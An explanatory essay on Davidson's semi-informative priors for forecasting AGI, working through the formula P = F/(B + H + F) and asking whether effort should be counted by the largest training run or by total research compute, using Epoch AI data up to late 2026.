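# Which measure of compute should count as effort toward AGI

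## How computation can be used to count effort toward AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no more than a human's cost. People who forecast its arrival often ask how close present systems come to human performance, which problems remain, or how much training an AGI would need. Another method counts effort instead. Researchers have tried for decades without building AGI, and they will put in more effort in the years ahead. A forecaster can use those two amounts of effort, and a view of how hard the goal looked at the outset, to estimate the probability that AGI will be built in those years.

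Forecasters can count effort toward AGI in years, people or computation, which is the arithmetic that machines carry out when researchers build AI systems. The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a machine works. These quantities have grown so much that forecasters state their growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Growth from 1 to 1,000, for example, is three orders of magnitude. A compute series is a quantity of computation that a forecaster tracks year by year to count effort toward AGI. There are several such series, and switching between them can give a forecaster a quite different probability of AGI.

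### A forecaster who knows only the inputs

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report by Tom Davidson for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), turned the idea of counting effort into a detailed method. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which is usually treated as the start of AI research. Once a year, this person learns how many researchers worked in the field, how much computation they used, and whether AGI has arrived. By the start of 2021, it has not. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

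The forecaster may draw on general knowledge, such as that scientific fields with an ambitious goal have often reached it after some decades, or that inventions that transform all of working life are rare. The forecaster leaves out what AI researchers have achieved, surveys of experts, and any estimate of how much progress toward AGI has already been made. Davidson calls this an outside view in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, his shorter summary of the work. He offers the result as a starting point, which a forecaster then adjusts up or down based on evidence from AI itself.

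The method puts too much probability on AGI arriving in the near future, because the isolated forecaster cannot take the state of AI systems into account. In 2021, anyone who had looked at the best systems could judge that AGI was unlikely within the next year or two. The error is not trivial. Davidson's overall estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036, an average over several versions of the method, is 8.0%, and it falls to 4.6% if he assumes that AGI has not arrived by 2025.

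### From failed trials to a probability

The method builds on a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, began by holding every value of that chance equally likely, and updated on what happened. The probability that the next trial succeeds is then the number of past successes plus one, divided by the number of past trials plus two. If each year from 1957 to 2020 counts as one trial for AGI, there are 64 failures and no successes, so the rule gives a probability of 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the sixteen years to 2036.

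Laplace's rule also implies that the people at Dartmouth should have seen a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Those probabilities are implausibly high given how long ambitious research takes, and this initial optimism also makes the forecast for 2036 too high. Davidson therefore keeps the framework of Laplace's rule but lets four of its fixed inputs vary.

A trial is one unit of effort that might have produced AGI. In the simplest version, a trial is a calendar year. When effort is measured by computation, a trial is a 1% increase in the chosen compute series.

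The first-trial probability is the chance of success that the forecaster gives to the first trial, based on how hard AGI looked in advance. When each trial is a calendar year, Davidson prefers values between 1/1000 and 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. He bases these on comparisons with, for example, ambitious technologies that whole scientific fields set out to build, and famous mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians have resolved at a rate of roughly one in 170 per year. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak, although this input affects the answer more than any other.

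The number of virtual successes determines how fast the estimate falls as trials fail. The name comes from reading Laplace's rule as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before the real trials began. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives the example of a forecaster who starts with a chance of 1/100 per year and then sees 100 years of failure. With one virtual success the estimate drops to 1/200, and with ten it drops only to 1/110. Davidson thinks ten makes a forecaster too stubborn. He also rejects 0.1, which would lower the estimate to 1/1100 even though the failures were not very surprising. He favours values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly works with 1.

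The forecaster counts failed trials from the start date. Davidson mainly uses 1956 but also tests other dates, including 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy machines with about as much computing power as the brain.

With one virtual success the arithmetic is short. Write the first-trial probability as 1/N. That corresponds to one virtual success among N virtual trials, hence N − 1 virtual failures. After n real failures there is still one success, now among N + n trials, so the chance that the next trial succeeds is

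1/(N + n).

(With v virtual successes, the general expression is 1/(N + n/v), which shows why a small v makes the estimate fall fast.)

The chance that the next trial fails is therefore (N + n − 1)/(N + n). If it does fail, n goes up by one, and the chance that the following trial fails as well is (N + n)/(N + n + 1). To find the chance that all of the next m trials fail, multiply m such fractions together:

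(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1).

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. What remains is (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). Subtract this from one, and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m/(N + n + m − 1).

If each calendar year counts as one trial, then with N = 300, 64 failed years and 16 years to come, the formula gives 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2%, the figure Davidson reports. It gives 8.9% with N = 100 and 1.5% with N = 1000, both as in his table. Laplace's rule is the case N = 2, which gives 16/81, the 20% given earlier.

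In the denominator, 299 reflects how hard the task looked at the start, and 64 is the number of years without AGI. Those 64 years lower the probability by less than a percentage point, since without them it would be 16/315, or 5.1%. They matter much more to a forecaster who started out optimistic. Under Laplace's rule, they lower the probability for the same sixteen years from 94% to about 20%.

This calculation assumes that every year of research has the same underlying chance of producing AGI. But results build on one another, and AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson therefore builds a version in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own trials, and adjusts it so that the chance of AGI within the first hundred years stays the same. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 in the original version, the 4.2% becomes 5.4% with two required achievements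 and 6.9% with a hundred. If anything, then, assuming an equal chance every year lowers the result.

But the answer assumes that the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements are still missing. If they knew that three independent ones remained, and gave each a generous first-trial probability of one half, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 0.8%, compared with 20% if only one remained. The method doesn't apply to people who believe they know that much about the remaining obstacles, because they are no longer in the isolated forecaster's position.

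### Trials as percentage increases

The simplest way to count computation would be to treat each fixed amount, say 10^20 FLOP, as one trial. Davidson counts percentage increases instead, because he is deeply uncertain how much computation AGI would take, and his uncertainty spans many orders of magnitude. Counting fixed amounts can't represent uncertainty that wide. With one virtual success, the forecaster would start with an 80% probability that the requirement is between one ninth of its median and nine times its median, a range of 81 to 1, or less than two orders of magnitude.

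Fixed amounts also give odd results when the series grows exponentially. If the total doubles every year, next year brings as many trials as all past years together, so m = n, and once n is large the formula gives a one-half chance of success next year. It gives the same chance every year after that, however many years have already ended in failure. Davidson finds the same behaviour when he treats each researcher-year as a trial. After a thousand years of failed and ever-growing effort, the forecaster would be as confident about the coming year as before, so Davidson rejects the definition as unreasonable.

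Counting effort in percentage increases avoids this problem. Each doubling of the series contains about 70 increases of 1%, whether the series goes from 1 to 2 or from a trillion to two trillion. A forecaster can therefore keep learning from failure as the series grows.

Davidson supports the choice with a small economic model as well. Let A be the level of AI technology and C the amount of computation in the series. The model says that A rises in proportion to the increase in C, multiplied by A raised to a power φ:

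dA/dt = δ × dC/dt × A^φ,

where δ is a constant. If φ is positive, past progress makes further computation more productive; if φ is negative, ideas get harder to find. Divide both sides by A^φ and integrate, taking φ below 1 and starting from negligible levels, and A comes out proportional to C raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). With φ = 0.5, for example, A is proportional to C squared, and every 1% added to C raises A by 2.01%. A given percentage increase in computation thus always buys the same percentage increase in technology.

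The argument's last assumption is that each 1% increase in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. There is much less evidence for this than for the condition φ < 1, which is supported by the twentieth century, when the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. Davidson acknowledges that the last assumption is not trivial. The support for it is an impression that successive percentage gains in technology bring similar amounts of qualitative progress. Someone who thinks that AGI requires crossing a particular threshold will find this assumption the weakest step in the argument.

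Counting in percentages means counting in logarithms. If k trials take a series from C₀ to C₁, then 1.01^k = C₁/C₀, and k is the logarithm of C₁/C₀ divided by the logarithm of 1.01. One order of magnitude contains about 231 trials. Three quantities, all in orders of magnitude, are then enough:

- past growth, H, is how much the series grew from the start date to now;
- window growth, F, is how much the forecaster expects it to grow in the forecast period;
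- prior difficulty, B, is one divided by the first-trial probability, converted from trials into orders of magnitude.

So n = 231 × H and m = 231 × F. For trials this small, the difference between N and N − 1 is negligible, and N − 1 can stand as 231 × B. Put these into m/(N + n + m − 1), and the 231 cancels from top and bottom:

P = F/(B + H + F).

Here P is the probability of AGI within the forecast period, given that it has not arrived so far. Because the 231 no longer appears in the formula, the size of a trial doesn't affect P as long as the forecaster holds B fixed. For example, P would be the same if a trial were a 0.01% increase, which Davidson uses in his own calculations. H was zero at the start date, and P is then 50% when F equals B, so B is the growth by which the forecaster originally gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving.

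Suppose B is 10, past growth H is 12 and window growth F is 4. Then P = 4/26, or about 15%. If there were no past growth to count as failure, P would be 4/14, or about 29%. When B is much larger than H, the record of failure hardly matters and P is close to F/(B + F). When H is much larger than B, the original view of the difficulty hardly matters and P is close to F/(H + F), the value that Laplace's rule approaches.

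The formula has a long tail, which can be a defect. With B at 9, the starting belief gives a 10% chance that AGI arrives within one order of magnitude of growth and a 10% chance that it needs more than 81. Few people would want to defend the second estimate, and a forecaster with good reason to think that AGI will very probably arrive by a certain amount of computation should not use this method. Davidson's example is someone who knows that AGI needs more than 10^20 FLOP and is 90% sure that it needs no more than 10^40. To fit that upper limit, the method has to put more than half of the probability below 10^23, close to the lower limit. He recommends that such a person spread the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between the limits.

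### What follows for the choice of series

Multiplying a whole series by a constant doesn't change the resulting probability of AGI, because H and F depend only on ratios. If all AI research had always used exactly ten times as much computation as the largest training run, the two series would give the same probability for the same B. Likewise, an estimate of the world's computers that is three times too high in every year doesn't affect the result, but one that is three times too high today and correct for the start date adds about half an order of magnitude to H. Two series can therefore give different probabilities only if they differ in start date, past growth, future growth or B.

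The series has to start above zero, because growth from zero would be infinite. Davidson starts with the computation one dollar could buy in 1956, assuming this would not have been enough for AGI. A later start date reduces the past growth counted in H and so raises P, and the increase is larger when the first-trial probability is higher. When effort is measured in calendar years, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the probability from 4.2% to 4.8% if the first-trial probability is 1/300, and from 8.9% to 12% if it is 1/100.

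A series that grows at a steady rate adds the same number of trials every year, and so it counts like the calendar. Let the series grow by g orders of magnitude a year, over T past years and w years to come. Then H = gT and F = gw, and dividing through by g gives

P = w/(B/g + T + w).

This is the calendar formula with the prior difficulty measured in years of growth. If B/g is 299 years, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%, as before, whatever the value of g.

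Counting compute gives a different probability from counting calendar years when compute growth changes pace. With the same numbers, if compute grows at twice its old pace in the sixteen years after 2020, those years count as 32 and the probability rises to 32/395, or 8.1%. At half the old pace, they count as 8 and the probability falls to 2.2%. This explains much of the rise in Davidson's central estimate for 2036, from 4% with calendar years to 15% with computation, although a later start date in some of his compute models also contributes. Fast past growth alone does not justify a high probability, because a series that has always grown fast also includes many more past failures.

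A forecaster can count computation using one of three series. The largest training run is the most computation anyone has used to train a single AI system by a given date, and Davidson uses it to count his trials. Research compute is all the computation that goes into AI research and development, including experiments and failed runs. World capacity is the computation that all existing machines, or all AI chips, could perform in a given time. Each series can be measured in physical operations (FLOP) or in effective compute, which is FLOP multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Algorithmic efficiency rises as developers need less computation to reach a fixed level of performance, so a method that halves the FLOP required doubles the effective compute of the same machines.

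## The largest training run

When Davidson counts effort in computation, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest training run to date, so a run adds trials only if it uses more computation than any before it. If the largest run so far used 10^26 FLOP and a company trains a system with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, that run adds about 70 trials. Ten later runs of 10^26 FLOP each would add none.

In Davidson's economic model, the computation C that drives technology is now the size of the largest training run so far, so AI technology advances only when someone trains a bigger system. Nobody believes this literally, but the model can still be useful if, over decades, technology advances about as fast as that record grows.

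Davidson gives two reasons for using the largest training run. Ideally, he would count all the computation used in AI research and development, but that total is harder to measure and forecast, and the largest run may be a reasonable proxy for it. To serve as a proxy, the largest run only has to grow at the same pace as the total, because a constant ratio between them cancels out of the formula. He also finds it interesting to take the choice at face value, as the hypothesis that progress toward AGI comes from putting more computation into individual systems. This is a much stronger claim, because it implies that a year of heavy research spending without a bigger run includes no attempt that counts.

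An earlier draft of his work used the price of computation and counted each 1% fall as a trial. He prefers the record because it reflects both the price and how much developers are willing to spend.

### From one dollar in 1956 to GPT-3

The formula from the previous section, P = F/(B + H + F), needs past growth H, window growth F and prior difficulty B. Davidson's series starts with the computation that one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, according to data that his colleague Ajeya Cotra had collected. The record in September 2020 belonged to GPT-3, a language model from the company OpenAI, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and $4.6 million to train. Going from $1 to $4.6 million is growth of 6.7 orders of magnitude. Add the 11 from falling prices, and H is about 17.7. (Working backwards, a dollar in 1956 bought some 650,000 FLOP.)

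The one-dollar start is arbitrary, but it has little effect on the results. Davidson reports that starting from $10 or $100 would raise his results by only one or two percentage points, and with his central inputs the formula gives a rise of half a point or less.

For 2036, Davidson assumes that the price of computation falls by another two orders of magnitude, and he considers two levels of spending on the largest run. The low one is $100 million, which he calls conservative because spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. The high one is $100 billion, which he thinks plausible only if earlier investments pay off well enough to attract that much money. These are 1.3 and 4.3 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's $4.6 million. Adding the two orders of magnitude from the fall in price makes F 3.3 or 6.3.

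### How Davidson sets the prior difficulty

B takes more steps because Davidson has no direct way to estimate how hard AGI should have looked in FLOP. He starts from his calendar-year estimate, a first-trial probability of 1/300, and converts it in two stages.

A first-trial probability of 1/300 amounts to an even chance of AGI within 299 years of ordinary research. In the United States, the effective number of researchers grew by 4.3% a year on average between 1930 and 2014, and Davidson treats that as the pace of an ordinary field. Over 299 years at that pace, researcher-years grow by 299 × log10(1.043), or about 5.5 orders of magnitude. The rest of the conversion depends on a quantity that Davidson calls X, the number of doublings of the largest training run that are worth as much as one doubling of researcher-years. With X = 5, the prior difficulty is

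B = 299 × log10(1.043) × 5 = 27.3.

On these numbers, the forecaster in 1956 would have given even odds that AGI would arrive by the time the largest training run reached about 10^33 FLOP.

The evidence for X comes from image recognition. OpenAI found that over seven years better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard test, by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 doublings of efficiency. If total researcher-years grew by 11% a year, they doubled about once in that time, so one doubling of researcher-years was equivalent to 5.5 doublings of computation. Davidson uses 5 and notes that the true figure may be higher, because researchers also contribute in ways that a fixed test doesn't capture, such as inventing new kinds of system. He also admits that, strictly speaking, his isolated forecaster shouldn't know any of this.

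A high X is consistent with the common view that computation drove much of recent progress. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train notable AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, or about 15 doublings in seven years. Even if it takes five of these doublings to match one doubling of researcher-years, computation contributed about three times as much as the researchers did.

With B at 27.3 and H at 17.7, the formula gives 6.9% for the low spending case and 12.3% for the high one. Davidson's tables have 7.0% and 13%, and one of his footnotes has 6.9% and 12%. (The heading of his high-spending table gives the amount as $100 million. The numbers under it match $100 billion, and he plainly meant that.) The results depend a good deal on X:

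| X | Prior difficulty B | AGI by 2036, $100 million run | AGI by 2036, $100 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 13% | 22% |
| 5 | 27.3 | 7.0% | 13% |
| 10 | 54.7 | 4.4% | 8.1% |

The probabilities are Davidson's, and B follows from the expression above. The growth rate of an ordinary field matters as much as X because the two are multiplied together. Some individual fields grew at about 8.6% a year. If Davidson had used that rate, B would have been 53.6 and the probabilities about 4.5% and 8.2%, nearly the same as with X = 10. Neither input has much support, since X comes from a single benchmark and Davidson calls any choice of the growth rate somewhat arbitrary.

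A low X can also greatly raise the estimate, even when the starting point is very sceptical. With a first-trial probability of 1/3000 per year, counting calendar years gives a 0.52% chance of AGI by 2036, while counting increases in the largest training run, with X = 1 and high spending, gives 8.1%.

### Anchors from the brain and from evolution

Davidson's other way to set B is based on biology rather than on researchers. He takes his estimate of how much computation a brain performs from his colleague Joe Carlsmith, whose median figure for matching the brain's performance on cognitive tasks is 10^15 FLOP/s. Davidson derives three amounts from this figure.

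A human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in the 30 years a person takes to grow up and become generally intelligent. Under what Davidson calls the lifetime learning hypothesis, there was a 50% chance that AGI would exist by the time the largest run reached this amount. Under the brain debugging hypothesis, AGI was impossible before the largest run reached 10^21 FLOP, enough to run a brain-sized system for the roughly two weeks its developers would need to find its faults. Under the evolutionary hypothesis, there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives by the time the largest run reaches 10^41 FLOP, Cotra's estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems over evolution.

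Davidson uses these amounts in two combinations. The lifetime anchor keeps the start in 1956, with 50% at 10^24 FLOP, so B is 18.2. The formula then gives 8.5% and 15% for the two spending cases, close to his 8.9% and 16%. The evolutionary anchor starts counting at 10^21 FLOP, with 50% at 10^41, so B is 20. GPT-3 was only 2.5 orders of magnitude past that start, and the results are 13% and 22%.

So the evolutionary anchor gives the higher probability because it starts late, even though it treats AGI as the harder goal. A forecaster using it has seen hardly any failures, whereas one using the lifetime anchor has seen a long run of them and would have given AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2020.

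Davidson also tries a model without the formula's long tail. It gives a 20% chance that AGI needs more than 10^41 FLOP and spreads the other 80% evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude between 10^21 and 10^41, or 4% each. Ruling out the range below GPT-3 then gives 15% and 29%. With B at 27.3 and GPT-3 as the latest failure, the formula reaches a 50% chance only after another 45 orders of magnitude, at about 10^68 FLOP.

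He averages the four approaches (the conversion from researcher-years, the two anchors and the even spread) with equal weight and gets 11% for low spending and 20% for high spending, which leads to his central estimate of 15%. Two of the four have a late start date. The conversion from researcher-years alone gives about 10%, so about a third of the central estimate comes from choices unrelated to how fast the record grows.

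The clearest argument for the series is that these anchors are amounts for a single training run. A child's brain learns in one continuous process, which is more like one training run than a laboratory's whole budget. The argument is weaker for evolution. The 10^41 figure adds up the nervous systems of countless animals, most of which left no descendants, and that search is more like a research programme with many failed experiments. A forecaster who uses the evolutionary anchor could reasonably argue for comparing it with total research compute. Davidson doesn't literally believe any of the hypotheses, but he thinks they are useful guides to how large B should be.

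### The record since 2020

In Davidson's low-spending case, the largest training run in 2036 uses about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and in the high-spending case it uses a thousand times that.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The record grew by 3.2 orders of magnitude in the about five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, nearly as much as the 3.3 in Davidson's low case for sixteen years.

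Both of Davidson's assumptions were too cautious. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million, five times his conservative figure for 2036. If that cost can be compared with GPT-3's, spending accounts for 2.0 orders of magnitude of the growth and cheaper computation for the other 1.2. He had expected cheaper computation to contribute two orders of magnitude over the whole sixteen years. The price of computation now seems to be falling faster than he expected. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023, which would amount to 2.8 orders of magnitude in sixteen years.

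A forecaster with B at 27.3 would have given AGI a 6.7% chance of arriving between GPT-3 and Grok 4, so its absence barely counts against the method. The low case is useless now, because it leaves only a tenth of an order of magnitude for the eleven years after Grok 4, which gives a probability of 0.2% under the formula. The high case was 3.1 orders of magnitude beyond Grok 4, and the largest training run would reach it around 2030 at the growth rate of recent years.

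Epoch's growth rate of 4.4-fold a year is much higher than the long-run average. Davidson's series grew by 17.7 orders of magnitude from 1956 to 2020. At Epoch's rate, 6.4 of those came in the last ten years. The remaining 11.3 were spread over 54 years, at about 0.2 a year, or roughly 60% annual growth. So the record has grown about three times as fast since 2010, in orders of magnitude, as it did before. This is why measuring effort by the record gives a different answer from measuring it by calendar time. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending and the rest to better hardware.

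Epoch AI has recommended summarising growth in training compute over the most recent period as four- to fivefold a year. Training compute for language models grew faster than that until about mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest systems of other kinds, and has grown about fivefold a year since. The November 2026 dashboard still shows fivefold growth a year (0.7 orders of magnitude), or a doubling every 5.2 months.

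### Records nobody has announced

The largest known training run is currently behind the trend. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question opened in September 2025 on whether anyone will train a model with 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, describes Grok 4 as the largest model to date. A year later, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Fivefold growth would have produced a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then.

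Larger runs have probably taken place without published compute figures. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said it was the company's largest training run ever, using more than 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips used to train AI systems) in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI gave no FLOP figure. 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes an OpenAI vice-president as saying that these chips did the pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a press estimate of $500 million to $1 billion for the cost, assuming 100,000 chips running for 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 per chip per hour.

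A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that an H100, an older Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick, performs 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s and that a training run achieves 40% of that speed. On this basis the commenter estimated that two 2026 models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud, used about 10^27 FLOP each. Under the same assumptions, Astra's training run would have used 6 to 8 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 to 120 days if its chips were only as fast as H100s. That is probably too low, since OpenAI used a newer generation. Epoch AI puts the Texas site at the equivalent of 250,000 H100s in early 2026, and a run that used all of that capacity for the same period would have reached 1.6 to 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP. The record in late 2026 is therefore probably around 10^27 FLOP or a little above, which would mean growth of about fourfold a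 year since GPT-3.

The commenter counts operations on 8-bit numbers, which chips perform faster than operations on the more precise 16-bit numbers. Part of any new record could therefore come from developers switching from 16-bit to 8-bit operations.

Epoch AI builds its database of more than 3,500 models from developers' disclosures. Where these are insufficient, it estimates computation from the hardware, the duration of training or leaked information. It labels each estimate by its likely error, which can be a factor of 3, 10 or 30 in either direction. In several cases Epoch AI has inferred a model's computation from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. This is a sensible way to estimate a model's size, but it's awkward for Davidson's method, because the isolated forecaster isn't supposed to know what AI systems have achieved, and estimates based on benchmark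 scores reveal some of that.

These errors have little effect on the forecast. For a ten-year forecast from Grok 4, with B at 27.3 and fivefold growth a year, F is 7.0 and the probability is 12.7%. If the true record were 30 times higher, H would rise by 1.5 and the probability would fall only to 12.3%. Errors in the growth rate matter more. Epoch's 90% interval for it is fourfold to sixfold a year, which gives probabilities from 11% to 14%.

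Growth may not continue at that pace. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training runs and thinks that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers make up for it with more chips. Developers do seem to be planning for that. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has spoken of 400,000 GPUs for Astra's successor, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. How far such plans can go depends on the supply of chips.

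This treats every run so far as a failure, which some people in the industry would dispute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at Astra's launch that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and Infobae reports the same opinion from Huang. The evidence suggests that no system has yet met Davidson's definition of AGI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch tried six models, including the two that led its overall index of capabilities, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch is one small workplace, but a system that met the definition should have passed.

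### A better model with less computation

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the hardest case for this series. Epoch AI concludes that it probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, released that February. GPT-5 was the better model, and Epoch calls it a new state of the art, but it adds no trials because a system that uses less computation than an earlier one can't set a record.

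The reason is a change in how developers train language models. After pre-training comes post-training, which refines the model's behaviour and skills. Until recently, developers used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers worked out how to scale up post-training for what the industry calls reasoning models. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process reinforces whatever led to success. Tripling the computation for post-training became at least as useful as tripling it for pre-training. Epoch roughly estimates that the new techniques let developers cut pre-training about tenfold for the same performance. For example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could do as well with $20 million of pre-training and the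 same post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks that the company lacked the time, the computation for experiments and the high-quality training data, and that competition pushed it to release something soon. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding. The reception of GPT-4.5 may have mattered too. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, says that GPT-4.5 was widely seen as a disappointment, and quotes the Epoch analyst Josh You as saying that OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller ones. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP.

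A defender of the record can answer that this was a brief interruption, as Epoch predicted in September 2025. By one estimate, developers were increasing the computation for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at a hundredth of the pre-training budget matches it in eight months, and any further increase requires a larger run overall. Epoch therefore expected the next flagship to use more computation than GPT-4.5, and Astra, OpenAI's largest run ever, confirmed this. A lag of a year or so hardly matters to a forecast over ten or sixteen years.

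According to the same Epoch analysis, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, not just GPT-5, used less than three times as much computation as GPT-4 had, while the largest runs grew fivefold a year. The record therefore rose by a factor of about 56, or some 400 trials. Counting the best model available at each point instead would give fewer than 110. The largest runs included systems such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which didn't clearly outperform rival models. Davidson's definition counts a very large but unimpressive model as hundreds of failed attempts at AGI, and doesn't count a small model that advances the field.

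How to interpret GPT-5's smaller final run depends on why one tracks the largest training run. If the record is only a proxy for total research compute, GPT-5 shows the proxy becoming less accurate. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop in total than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If the hypothesis is instead that larger training runs drive progress, GPT-5 is direct evidence against it, at least over a year or two.

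### Capabilities have risen faster than the record

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, supports the same conclusion. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. By September 2026 the leader was GPT-6 Astra with 166 points, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports. Growth in the compute used for the largest training run didn't speed up to match. That compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude of growth therefore came with a rise of about 20 points in the best score, compared with about 9 for models without reasoning.

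This bears on Davidson's assumption that every 1% increase in the record brings a similar amount of progress. If index points measure progress even roughly, the same growth in the record has recently brought more than twice as much progress as it would have without the new training methods. A forecaster who measures effort by the record would then undercount effort after 2024.

I don't put much weight on the exact ratio. Index points have no fixed relation to the level of technology A in Davidson's model, and a benchmark can become easier for reasons that have little to do with AGI. Epoch also changed the statistical method behind the index in November 2026. But the comparison does support the view that something the record leaves out, such as experiments or better algorithms, has contributed a good part of the progress.

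### Where one run ends

The series also needs a rule for what belongs to a run. Epoch counts the computation of the final training run. This rule was easy to apply when a developer trained a model once on text from the internet, but it is harder to apply now that models help to train other models.

Suppose a developer trains a large model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, then uses it to write training material, called synthetic data, for a smaller model that takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The developer could also train the small model to imitate the large one's outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch asks whether the small model's total should include the large one's computation, but leaves the question open. Under a narrow rule that excludes it, the small model used a tenth of the record and adds no trials. Under an inclusive rule, its total is 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which beats the record by 10% and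 adds about ten trials.

The narrow rule leaves out computation that the small model could not exist without. The inclusive rule makes almost any successor the largest run so far, because the successor's total includes its teacher's. Such cases are no longer unusual. Axios reports that Astra is OpenAI's first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training. If a developer's models keep training their successors, the inclusive rule will eventually count most of the training computation the developer has ever used. The series would then measure something close to cumulative research compute instead of the largest single run.

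## All computation used in AI research

Davidson would ideally define a trial as a 1% increase in all the computation used in AI research and development to date. This total includes the computation for a large model, the smaller model it teaches and the runs that failed along the way, so nobody has to decide where one run ends and another begins.

The case for this series is that it counts the work a developer does besides the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of which ideas work, and models that companies train and never release. A failed run is the clearest example of a failed attempt, yet the record of largest training runs leaves out every failure smaller than the largest run so far. The experiments also produce the methods that large runs use. GPT-5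 did better than a bigger model because researchers had learned from experiments how to scale up reinforcement learning, and none of those experiments was large enough to set a record.

In Davidson's economic model, a trial is a percentage gain in AI technology, so an experiment counts if it raises the level from which the next large system starts, even if it could never have been AGI itself. This partly answers the objection to counting experiments that use a thousandth of a leading model's computation. Someone who thinks that only very large systems have any chance of being AGI still has a reason to prefer the largest run as the measure.

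### Yearly use and the total to date

Research compute can mean the amount that researchers use in a year (a flow) or everything they have used so far (a stock). The two are interchangeable as long as growth is steady. If research compute triples every year, the total at the end of a year is that year's use plus a third as much from the year before, a ninth from the year before that, and so on, which adds up to 1.5 times the latest year's use. More generally, if use grows by a factor of k each year, the total is k/(k − 1) times the latest year's use. A constant multiple doesn't affect the probability of AGI, so with yearly tripling both measures add 110 trials a year.

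Yearly use and total use to date give different numbers of trials when growth changes. Suppose yearly use stops growing and stays at its last level. Measuring yearly use then gives no new trials, and if use fell, it would give a negative number, which makes no sense. The total keeps growing, from 1.5 times the yearly level to 2.5 times and then 3.5 times, which gives 51 trials in the first flat year and 34 in the second.

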